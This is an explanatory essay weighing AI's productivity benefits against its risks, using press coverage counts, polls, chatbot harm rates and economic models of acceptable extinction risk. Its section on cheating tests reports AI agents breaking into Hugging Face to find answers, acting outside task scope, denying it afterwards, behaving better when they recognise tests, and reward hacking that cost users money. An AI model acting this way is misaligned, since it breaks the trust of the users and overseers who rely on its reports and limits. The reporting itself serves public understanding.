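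CARMA also sorted the articles by whether they presented AI mainly as an opportunity or as a risk. Opportunity still led by 59 per cent to 41, a smaller lead than in 2025, when the split was 72 to 28. An advocate could therefore accurately report that only a third of coverage in those three months was positive, and a critic could just as accurately report that well over half of it presented AI as an opportunity.

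Up to the middle of 2026, the press gave AI's benefits more attention than its harms in nearly every count, and efficiency was the benefit journalists mentioned most. The claim that the benefits get too little attention is therefore mostly wrong for that period. It has become more plausible since then, but it is unclear from the older counts whether coverage is lopsided now. CARMA's figures stop at the end of September, and no published analysis appears to cover October and November, when warnings from AI companies' own staff were widely reported and data centers became an election issue.

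### What Americans tell pollsters

Four polls that asked different questions about AI all found Americans more negative than positive. Pew Research Center asked in June 2026 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports whether people think AI does more harm or more good. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* covers opinions of its effect on society today, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* covers the effect people expect it to have on the country over the next decade.

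| Question | Positive answer | Negative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings about AI in daily life | 9% more excited than concerned | 52% more concerned than excited |
| More good or more harm | 9% more good | 39% more harm |
| Effect on society today | 10% positive | 35% negative |
| Effect on the United States over ten years | 17% positive | 42% negative |

The table leaves out the many people in the middle. In Gallup's survey, 52 per cent said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Another 9 per cent saw more good than harm, so 61 per cent of Americans think AI does at least as much good as harm. A majority in the Ipsos survey likewise called AI's effect mixed. These people say they have noticed some benefits.

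Public concern about AI also predates the alarming news of the summer and autumn. In Pew's surveys, the share of people who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. The latest of these surveys took place in June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. Gallup's results have varied more. The share who saw more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, fell to 31 per cent by 2025 and rose to 39 per cent in 2026. The rise was largest among adults under 30, from 36 to 47 per cent.

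*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from October in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation.

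People can find AI useful and still want it to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they are optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs. Just Capital (2026), an organization that polls the public on corporate behavior, found in June that public confidence in AI's benefits for business and the economy was growing. There is little sign so far that this growing confidence has reduced concern, as it should have if people were worried only because they hadn't heard about the benefits, which is what Schmidt and Altman suggest.

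### Do warnings change what people worry about?

Pew's figures suggest that the news does not determine public opinion about AI. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited in 2025, when most coverage was favorable, and the proportion hardly changed when coverage became more negative in early 2026. CARMA's own survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries found that public trust in AI rose from 26 to 30 per cent between 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, signals of trust in media coverage fell from 35 to 26 per cent, Marketing-Interactive reports. Sanchis suggests that people's everyday experience with AI now matters more than headlines, which is plausible, but an annual survey cannot test it.

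In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect of headlines directly, through an experiment in which they decided who read what. Their question came from a dispute among people who worry about AI, some of whom argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening, such as discrimination. Nielsen's essay cites the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who makes this criticism of what she calls the "AI panic".

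Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about different risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were considerably more concerned about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

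This result is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more concern about one risk must leave less for another. It is weaker evidence against the advocates' complaint that warnings displace awareness of benefits, because someone who becomes frightened of AI may stop trying it and never find out what it can do. The participants also answered right after reading a few headlines, and months of alarming news could have an effect that a few minutes of reading does not.

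More positive messages from the industry might not help much either. Sanchis found that academics were the most trusted sources on AI and chief executives were among the least trusted, although chief executives generated the most positive coverage. Nearly six in ten people thought companies exaggerated their use of AI. Executives also tend to announce productivity gains and job cuts together. CARMA's *Why your AI Messaging is losing its Audience* reports that 52 per cent of articles linking executives' statements about AI to layoffs or restructuring were negative and 18 per cent were positive.

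### Do people who use AI like it more?

If non-users are negative about AI because they have never seen what it can do, wider use should make the public more positive. Comparisons between countries seem to support this. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, finds that Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI, while North America and Europe are more skeptical. In 2025, 58 per cent of employees worldwide used AI at work at least semiregularly, and more than 80 per cent did in India, China, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. According to the report, India and Nigeria ranked highest for both use and trust, and Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic were low on both.

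But these countries differ in many other ways. A fast-growing economy may make people hopeful about any new technology, and online surveys in poorer countries often reach mainly educated city dwellers. News coverage differs too, as Piper and Pearman found. A correlation between countries also may not hold among individuals. India could rank highest overall even if its users were less trusting than its non-users.

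Americans have recently been using AI more while approving of it less. Gallup found that 70 per cent of Americans now consider themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 per cent in 2024, but that opinion has become more negative. Landymore reports in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* that only 16 per cent of Pew's 2026 respondents expected AI to have a positive effect, even though Americans were using chatbots more than ever.

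In the Northeastern University survey of American workers, however, AI users were five times as likely as non-users to say that AI was making people in their line of work more productive. The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker at USC* (2025) found that familiarity with AI and attitudes toward it explained how Americans saw and used it better than age, sex or other demographics did.

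Someone who saves an hour with a chatbot may come to like AI, but people who already like AI are more likely to try a chatbot. A person's job can also lead them both to use AI and to like it, since programmers, for example, have more to gain from AI than cooks do.

The spread of AI also complicates comparisons of users' approval over time. Suppose 20 people out of 100 use AI by choice and 16 of them approve of it. Employers then make another 30 people use it, of whom six approve. Approval among users has fallen from 80 per cent to 44 per cent (22 out of 50), but nobody has changed their mind. A pollster who saw only the two percentages might conclude that experience with AI had put people off.

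Following the same people before and after they start using AI would solve this last problem, and giving access at random would solve the others. Noy and Zhang's experiment came close, and showed that trying the tool changes behavior. With a few survey questions added at the end, a similar experiment could test whether trying the tool also changes people's views about AI's effect on society.

### Are people wrong about the benefits?

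The polls are a poor test of whether people underestimate how much AI helps its users, because a respondent can say that AI does more harm than good and still know how much time it saves.

One Gallup question comes closer to testing this, and the answers give the advocates some support. In both 2023 and 2026, Americans tended to say AI was worse than people at every task on a list that included driving a car, giving medical advice and helping students with homework. AI improved greatly between the two surveys, but the share calling it worse fell by only seven percentage points for driving and five for medical advice. Public beliefs about what AI can do seem to change slowly. However, the question was about ability, and a capable system does not necessarily save its users much time.

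People can also overestimate the benefits, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. No pollster appears to have asked the public how much time AI saves the average worker. Surveys of workers suggest it saves roughly half an hour to an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, so someone who believed it saved no time would be wrong by that much, or by less if workers exaggerate.

Correcting the error might also change less than the advocates hope. In the Annenberg survey, 65 per cent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. ScienceBlog reports that 43 per cent agreed even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country.

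## Whether warnings about AI rest on isolated worst cases

The advocates' third claim, that warnings about AI rest on anecdotes about worst cases, has to be checked against the evidence behind the warnings. That evidence includes single frightening incidents, large-scale measurements, and forecasts about systems that nobody has built. Opinion polls cannot test the claim, because Americans would give the same pessimistic answers whether they had read too many alarming stories or had good reasons to worry.

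### Why frightening stories spread

In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, they asked whether letters such as K appear more often first or third in English words. Most people said first, because words that begin with K are easier to think of, but K appears third more often.

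News coverage can have the same effect. Suppose people have a million conversations with chatbots and ten go disturbingly wrong. If reporters write about five of those ten and five of the others, half of the conversations readers hear about are disturbing, although the true rate is one in 100,000. This can happen even if every article is accurate.

Readers also tend to pay more attention to bad news than to good, which is called negativity bias. The media researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt gives several examples in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. In February 2023, The New York Times published columnist Kevin Roose's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which became known for the chatbot, "Sydney", trying to break up his marriage. Microsoft's chief technology officer called it one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history. Later that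 year, a Guardian journalist wrote that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best cases.

This strengthens the advocates' case because article counts, which mostly found favorable coverage until mid-2026, don't measure how many people read each article. If nine favorable articles have 10,000 readers each and one frightening article has 50,000, the frightening one is a tenth of the coverage but has more than a third of the readership.

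Weiss-Blatt's own evidence on readership, though, is a handful of memorable hits. She does not count the alarming articles that few people read, so her examples cannot show how large the effect is.

She also argues that journalists rarely explain where talk of extinction comes from. She traces it to two overlapping movements: rationalism, which grew up around online forums and tries to improve people's reasoning, and effective altruism, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. A few very rich donors have paid for much of their work on AI. Readers should know this, but it does not show who is right, and neither do the advocates' investments.

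Her history of the movements is also evidence against the idea that the warnings come from horror stories. One of the organizations she names, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in 2000, more than two decades before Sydney. Stories like Roose's may explain why the public began to listen, but the older arguments cannot have come from them.

### What a single case can show

One case is enough to prove that something can happen. Roose's conversation showed that a major company had released a chatbot capable of behaving very strangely, but it didn't show whether one user in ten or one in a million encountered such behavior.

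It is hard to tell from a single case what caused the harm. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* describes a family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. A court hearing such a case can read the messages and decide whether the company is responsible, but it cannot observe what the teenager would have done without the chatbot. Its verdict also would not show how many other users are in danger.

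The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes the suicides and episodes of psychosis reported in the media as "isolated cases" and finds no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. So the advocates are right that press stories alone cannot show how often chatbots cause such harm. But the review also notes a lack of systematic studies, so researchers have barely looked for the effect and have not ruled it out.

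Even a large collection of AI failures can't show how common they are unless somebody also knows how many times nothing went wrong. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, describes a collection of more than 3,000 examples from real use of reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating. The worst examples cost people thousands of dollars. Three thousand cases are hardly isolated, but the rate would be about 1 per cent if they came from 300,000 tasks and about one in 100,000 if they came from 300 million.

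Databases of AI incidents have the same gap. They provide most of the evidence on harm from AI-generated fake content, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but many victims of fraud don't report it out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. The count may rise because harm is increasing or because more people are looking for it, and in either case the true total could be far higher.

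### How many ChatGPT users show signs of distress

Some companies can measure a problem's base rate, meaning how often it occurs among all their users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

To turn the rate into a number of people, it has to be multiplied by the number of users. The Australian Psychological Society put that at more than 800 million a week:

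0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar calculation for psychosis and mania but assumes 700 million users. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumed number of users.

| Possible sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Out of 700 million | Out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,050,000 | 1,200,000 |
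| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 490,000 | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,050,000 | 1,200,000 |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows would count them twice.

The same data can sound reassuring as a rate and alarming as a number, so a reader needs both to judge the problem. OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare, and 99.85 per cent of weekly users show no explicit sign of suicidal planning. The psychologists' headline was about a million users in distress.

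Both figures are rough, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, partly because detecting anything this rare produces false alarms. Suppose the true share is only 0.1 per cent, or 800,000 people, and the detection system finds 90 per cent of them, or 720,000. If it also wrongly flags just 0.06 per cent of everyone else, that adds about 480,000 people. The total is again 1.2 million, but two in five are false alarms. A system that misses more people could just as easily produce a total that is too low. OpenAI's announcement does not give the error rates needed to tell whether its total is too high or too low.

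Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused anybody's distress. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are in crisis, and some probably turn to a chatbot because they are in crisis. Comparing users with non-users would not settle the matter either, because studies suggest that people who are already vulnerable use AI more. Chatbots could also harm some people and help others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that chatbots designed for mental health care bring small to moderate improvements in depression.

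What ChatGPT tells these people matters even if it caused none of their distress. If one in 100 of the 1.2 million got a harmful answer, that would be 12,000 people every week. In a test using difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI found that its updated model gave acceptable answers 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. The company chose hard conversations on purpose, so the remaining 9 per cent is not the failure rate in ordinary use. But the improvement shows that the earlier model's answers needed fixing, and that worrying about these conversations was reasonable.

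### Harms with a clearer cause

The cause is much clearer for fake intimate images, since AI makes them. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 per cent, or about 350 people, said that somebody had generated such images of them without their consent. The true figure could be higher, because some victims never find out that the images exist, or lower, because some respondents may be mistaken, but the harm is too common to be fairly called an isolated worst case.

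Measurement can also show that a fear is exaggerated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which cites the survey, also cites an estimate that AI produced only around 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media. The report found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread outside the laboratory, or that it works better in real-world use than what people write. Memorable examples may well have misled somebody who believes that deepfakes now make up most online misinformation, as the advocates suspect.

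### Tests that look for cheating

Few people outside AI companies can see how often AI agents misbehave in real work, so researchers set up tests instead. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* ("OpenAI and Anthropic agents cheat far less than competitors", 2026) reports that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to look for the answers.

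The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that month that every model it had tested on such evaluations attempted to cheat at least some of the time. It defined cheating as any action that was prohibited or outside the scope of the task. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit it.

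Those were cybersecurity tasks, in which getting around a barrier is often the goal. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. The table shows some of the results, including those InternetUA reported for Claude and Grok.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
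|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates this high are hard to dismiss as a few bad anecdotes, but they vary widely, and some current models hardly ever cheat. Being new doesn't guarantee good behavior. Gemini 4 Hydrogen came out within a week of GPT-6.2 Astra and cheated more than 20 times as often.

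Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it doesn't show how the cheating is distributed among them. A model that always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23 would score 8 per cent, the same as one that cheated in 8 per cent of runs in every scenario. The first model would be completely unreliable at a few kinds of work and trustworthy at the rest. Gray Swan sensibly keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in models' training data, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge how closely the scenarios resemble their own work.

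A contrived test scenario can make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic, writing about its own audits, says that how much an alarming transcript should change anyone's view of the risk depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. Tests can also make a model look safer than it is, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave better when they recognize a test.

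Most of this cheating does little damage by itself, since an agent that fakes a passing result on a small program wastes only a few hours of someone's time. The LessWrong post argues that losses are small only because people still give agents small jobs. In Anthropic research from August, which InternetUA mentions, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways, which suggests another reason for concern. These points don't show that a catastrophe will follow, but they explain why safety researchers care about an apparently minor fault.

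### Forecasts about systems nobody has built

The most alarming warnings about AI cannot be based on measured rates. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that his warning was viewed 142 million times on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill humanity and estimated the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

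In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) says Hubinger's number looks "plucked out of thin air". He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say but objects that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at it. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face breach. This is close to the advocates' complaint, because Coxon used one vivid incident to support a forecast about all of humanity.

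Ball is right that nobody measured Hubinger's 10 per cent. It is a degree of belief, and a single degree of belief is usually hard to check. If a weather forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on each of 100 days, we can check whether it rained on about ten of them. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on human extinction this way. Hubinger's figure shows that a well-informed person is very worried, but it would be a mistake to make much of the difference between 10 per cent and 5.

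Several such estimates together may also be weaker evidence than they seem. Weiss-Blatt quotes the head of LessWrong as writing that the forum's ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If ten researchers learned the same arguments from the same people, their similar estimates are closer to one independent opinion than to ten.

The case for catastrophic risk is mainly an argument that AI systems are becoming more capable and better at acting alone, while the methods for controlling them remain unreliable. This is a forecast rather than a measurement, but it does not rest on anecdotes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that evidence on such future risks comes from modeling, laboratory studies and theory. It concluded from research published before December 2025 that the systems of the time could not yet escape human control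 but were improving at the relevant skills. Critics may reject any step of this argument, but showing that Microsoft's Sydney was an unusual chatbot does not refute it.

Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on the Hugging Face breach. She points out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She says the operators could have switched it off at any time had they been paying attention. Her account weakens the breach as evidence that AI cannot be controlled, but it also shows that a leading company failed to control its model, which the people issuing warnings would count as part of the danger.

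Ball would rather talk about fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse images, and worries that talk of extinction distracts from them, although Hoes and Gilardi's experiment found no such effect. This dispute is about which dangers deserve attention, so it doesn't support the view that people should worry less about AI overall.

### Why a lack of past disasters proves little

A tail risk leaves few past cases to count. Suppose AI has carried a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe per decade since ChatGPT appeared four years ago, spread evenly over time. The chance of getting through those four years safely would have been

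0.9^(4/10) ≈ 0.96

If there had been no risk, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would have been 1. Someone who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now give the dangerous one a probability of 0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 1), or about 49 per cent, a drop of about one percentage point. The drop should be even smaller if the risk comes mainly from more capable systems that do not exist yet.

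A scientific panel set up by the United Nations warned in 2026 that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to beSpacific's *UN – Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for this risk and the opposite one, that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work.

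But people could use the same reasoning to defend almost any prophecy of doom. Someone who thinks next year's phones will end civilization can also say that the absence of past cases proves nothing. A warning about a tail risk therefore needs a believable account of how the disaster would happen, and ideally early signs that researchers can look for. Warnings about AI have some of both, including rising capabilities and agents that break rules to finish a task. A separate question is how much weight a small and very uncertain probability deserves against benefits people already enjoy.

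### Anecdotes about the benefits

Claims about AI's benefits have the same weaknesses. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, and Ball is as scornful of him as he is of Hubinger. Hassabis and Hubinger are both predicting something without precedent, and neither forecast has a track record behind it.

Single success stories can mislead in the same way as single horror stories. The man in the Danish newspaper headline saves ten hours a week with ChatGPT, roughly three to seven times what typical users report in surveys, and even those self-reports may be too high. He may really save ten hours, but his story, like Roose's evening with Sydney, made the news because it was unusual.

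## How productivity gains can be weighed against risks

An hour saved on email and a small chance of disaster have no common unit, so economists usually convert both into money or years of life by asking what people would give up to get the benefit or avoid the danger. The conversion is crude, but anyone who attempts it has to state how large the benefit is and how likely the harm is.

### What users would want to be paid to stop

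Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so their spending is a poor measure of what they gain. Economists instead estimate consumer surplus, the difference between the most someone would pay for a product and its price. If a subscription costs $20 a month and a user would have paid up to $50, her surplus is $30 a month.

Researchers can estimate the surplus with a choice experiment, in which they offer people money to go without the product. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, analyzed the answers of 1,908 American users in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one sum, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. A single yes or no reveals little about one person, but many answers together show how the share who accept rises with the offer. The researchers fitted the curve

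*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*α* + *β*·ln *p*))

where *P* is the probability that a user accepts an offer of *p* dollars. The median value is the offer that half of users would accept. The average value is the area under the matching curve of refusals, up to $500.

The average was $124.50 a month and the median $11.48. About 12 per cent of respondents would not give up access even for $500. The calculation values their access at $500, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50. The true average is higher if some of them would have demanded thousands, and lower if they refused without taking the question seriously.

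The yearly total is the average multiplied by the number of users and by 12 months. The first row of the table comes from *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, a Wall Street Journal article by Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025).

| Period | Average value per month | US users | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $98 | 82 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | 99 million | $116 billion |
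| March 2026 | $124.50 | 115 million | $172 billion |

By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that tracks the estimate. All of the growth since March came from additional users. The average value per user fell slightly, perhaps because people who start later have less use for the tools.

The blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) points out that $97 billion was about 0.33 per cent of US GDP in 2024, less than its author had expected. $183 billion is about 0.6 per cent of the same GDP. The comparison is loose because GDP also leaves out the surplus people get from everything else they buy, such as tap water and antibiotics.

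These totals could be too high or too low. They count only users aged 18 to 64, although the survey included older people. The question was also hypothetical, so nobody had to give up anything. In some earlier experiments of this kind, which Brynjolfsson (2025) describes in a set of slides, participants risked losing the product.

Adding up the answers is also a problem because each person considered giving up AI alone, while classmates and colleagues kept it. A student might demand $200 to make up for falling behind the others, but lose much less if everyone stopped at once. Nearly half of the respondents used AI for their jobs, so adding the surplus to the hours that workers report saving would count some benefits twice.

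### Time saved at home

Part of the surplus comes from chores and private questions. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, cite a late 2024 survey in which 34 per cent of respondents had used generative AI outside work and 26 per cent of employed people had used it on the job. Their own study uses browsing records from more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024.

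To limit selection effects, Blank and colleagues looked at what each household browsed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and scored how much of it a chatbot could help with. They compared households with high and low scores. They estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised the leisure share of browsing time by about 30 percentage points and left time on productive tasks, such as education and job hunting, unchanged. Using a model of how people divide their time, they infer that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76 to 176 per cent more efficient.

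That range is less reliable than the browsing records behind it. Productive time did not fall, so the additional leisure browsing must have replaced something the data do not cover, perhaps television or time on a phone. The researchers also had no data on how much people got done. A household with a score one standard deviation higher was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT. Because the method attributes the whole difference in leisure to a few adopters, a small flaw in the comparison would cause a large error in the estimate. The study is reasonable evidence that people gain free time from using AI at home, but it does not reliably show how much they gain.

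### Growth against extinction

The most extreme harm is the death of everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much of that risk would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. Spread over the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left, this is $250,000 a year. Average annual consumption was about $40,000 per person, so a year of life was worth about six times that, a ratio Jones calls *v*.

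In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. If *v*, the value of life measured in years of consumption, is 6, another year of AI brings an expected loss of 6 per cent of a year's consumption and a gain of 10 per cent, so it is worth having. As people get richer, *v* rises, because an additional dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. When *v* reaches 10, the expected loss equals the gain, and it is best to stop using AI.

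How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of additional consumption shrinks. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. Under that assumption, and with a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, people should use the AI for 40 years and become 55 times as rich, at a cumulative extinction risk of one in three. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should never start, because the expected loss in the first year is 12 per cent and the gain is only 10 per cent. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

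Many economists think that utility flattens faster than logarithmic utility does as consumption rises. They describe the speed with a number, *γ*, which is 1 in the logarithmic case. When *γ* is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume. With *γ* = 2 and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, it is best to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and have run a total risk of 4 per cent.

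### How much risk a 3 per cent gain would justify

A growth rate of 10 per cent is far from anything that users of today's chatbots experience, but the same reasoning works for small gains. Set today's consumption at 1 and the value of being dead at 0, so that with logarithmic utility a year of life is worth *v* + ln *c* when consumption is *c*. A technology raises everybody's consumption permanently by a fraction *g*, but with probability *δ* it kills everyone at the start. It is worth accepting if

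(1 − *δ*) × (*v* + ln(1 + *g*)) ≥ *v*

which means that the risk can be at most

*δ* = ln(1 + *g*) / (*v* + ln(1 + *g*))

With *g* = 3 per cent and *v* = 6, this is 0.0296 ÷ 6.0296, or about 0.5 per cent. Roughly, if a year of life is worth 600 per cent of a year's consumption, a gain of 3 per cent of that consumption justifies a risk of 3 in 600.

A 3 per cent gain is about right for the average American user but far too high for the median user. The average value of $124.50 a month comes to $1,494 a year, or 2.7 per cent of the $56,000 that Americans consumed per person in 2023. The median user's $138 a year is 0.25 per cent of that consumption, which would justify a risk of about one in 2,400. Using the $56,000 figure to calculate *v* would lower it from 6 to about 4.5, which would raise the risk limit for a 3 per cent gain to 0.65 per cent.

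The table shows the highest acceptable risk for larger gains and for utility that flattens faster, with *v* = 6.

| Permanent rise in consumption | Logarithmic (*γ* = 1) | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.49% | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| To twice today's level | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| To ten times today's level | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| Without limit | 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

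The choice of *γ* hardly affects the result for gains of the size that users get now, since all three columns give a limit of about half a per cent. It matters much more for unlimited wealth. With logarithmic utility, any chance of survival would make that gamble worthwhile, which Jones finds unappealing. His more detailed model gives even lower limits for unlimited wealth, 7.1 per cent for *γ* = 2 and 2.6 per cent for *γ* = 3, because it accounts for people growing richer even without AI.

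The limit of half a per cent depends on the generous assumptions that the gain lasts forever and reaches everyone equally. The calculation also treats extinction as no worse than eight billion separate deaths, although many people feel that the end of humanity would be a further loss. Finally, it assumes that the gain is impossible without the danger. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is more than 20 times the limit, but he was not estimating the danger of everyday uses such as help with email.

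### Longer lives and future generations

The acceptable risk rises steeply if AI also makes people live longer. Suppose AI left consumption unchanged but lengthened everyone's remaining life by 1 per cent, or about five months for someone with 40 years left. Without discounting, the acceptable risk would be 1 − 1/1.01, or almost 1 per cent, which is twice the figure for a 3 per cent rise in consumption. Extra years are measured in the same unit as the lives at risk, and they are worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one.

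Jones gets the same result on a larger scale. With *γ* = 2 and growth of 10 per cent a year, he finds that a one-off extinction risk of up to 4.9 per cent is acceptable. If AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in his model, the limit rises to 29 per cent. So the economic case for accepting a serious risk depends mostly on medicine. Karnal and Kreiter's investments in drug discovery are closer to that case than anything in the productivity trials, though nobody has yet shown an effect as large as halving the death rate.

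Counting future generations leaves the limit in the worked case at half a per cent if every future person also stands to gain 3 per cent and to lose a whole life, because both sides of the comparison grow together. But caution delays most benefits rather than preventing them. If it delays the 3 per cent gain by ten years, people lose only ten years of that gain. Avoiding that loss justifies a risk of about 0.12 per cent when weighed against the 40 years that people alive today have left, and about 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000, when weighed against a thousand years of human history still to come.

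In Jones's own model, the limit on acceptable risk also falls toward zero as the future counts for more, unless AI lengthens life, in which case the limit rises. With halved death rates and very little discounting, he finds that even a 90 per cent risk can be acceptable, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. The figure is so high partly because the model holds the birth rate constant while fewer people die, which makes the population grow faster. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy still justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

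However, people can want more spent on safety without caring about distant generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use supports spending much more to reduce the risk of catastrophes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, quantifies a similar argument. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. After allowing for the chance that the money achieves little, he finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios.

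One per cent of US GDP was about $293 billion in 2024, more than the whole estimated consumer surplus from generative AI. Jones's figure depends on how well safety spending works, which nobody has measured. In his baseline, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If the risk is low and the spending ineffective, he finds that the best amount to spend can be zero.

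### What a particular rule would give up

Governments rarely have to accept or reject AI as a whole, so they can judge a policy by counting only what it would change, which economists call reasoning at the margin. If a government banned chatbots, users would lose everything they gain from them, but if it made a company test a new model for three months before release, users would lose only the new model's advantage over the old one for those three months.

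The surplus estimates give a rough idea of the difference. If a rule had frozen all public models as they were in July 2025, users would have kept a surplus of $116 billion a year. By March 2026, they would have been missing out on at most $56 billion a year, and less if some of the new users would have started using AI despite the freeze. Citing the full $172 billion against such a rule would have overstated its cost to users at least threefold.

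The newest models matter more to some people than these estimates suggest. In METR's pilot trial, changing only the model nearly halved the time a programming task took. The estimates also leave out gains to companies and scientists, so the losses from a freeze could be far larger than chatbot users would notice.

The risks also differ between existing tools and stronger models. Existing tools already produce fake intimate images and give bad answers to people in distress, so rules against these harms have to apply to those tools, though blocking such images need not slow ordinary work such as writing a report. Warnings about losing control of AI are mostly about stronger models, so Americans who tell pollsters they want AI slowed but not stopped are being consistent.

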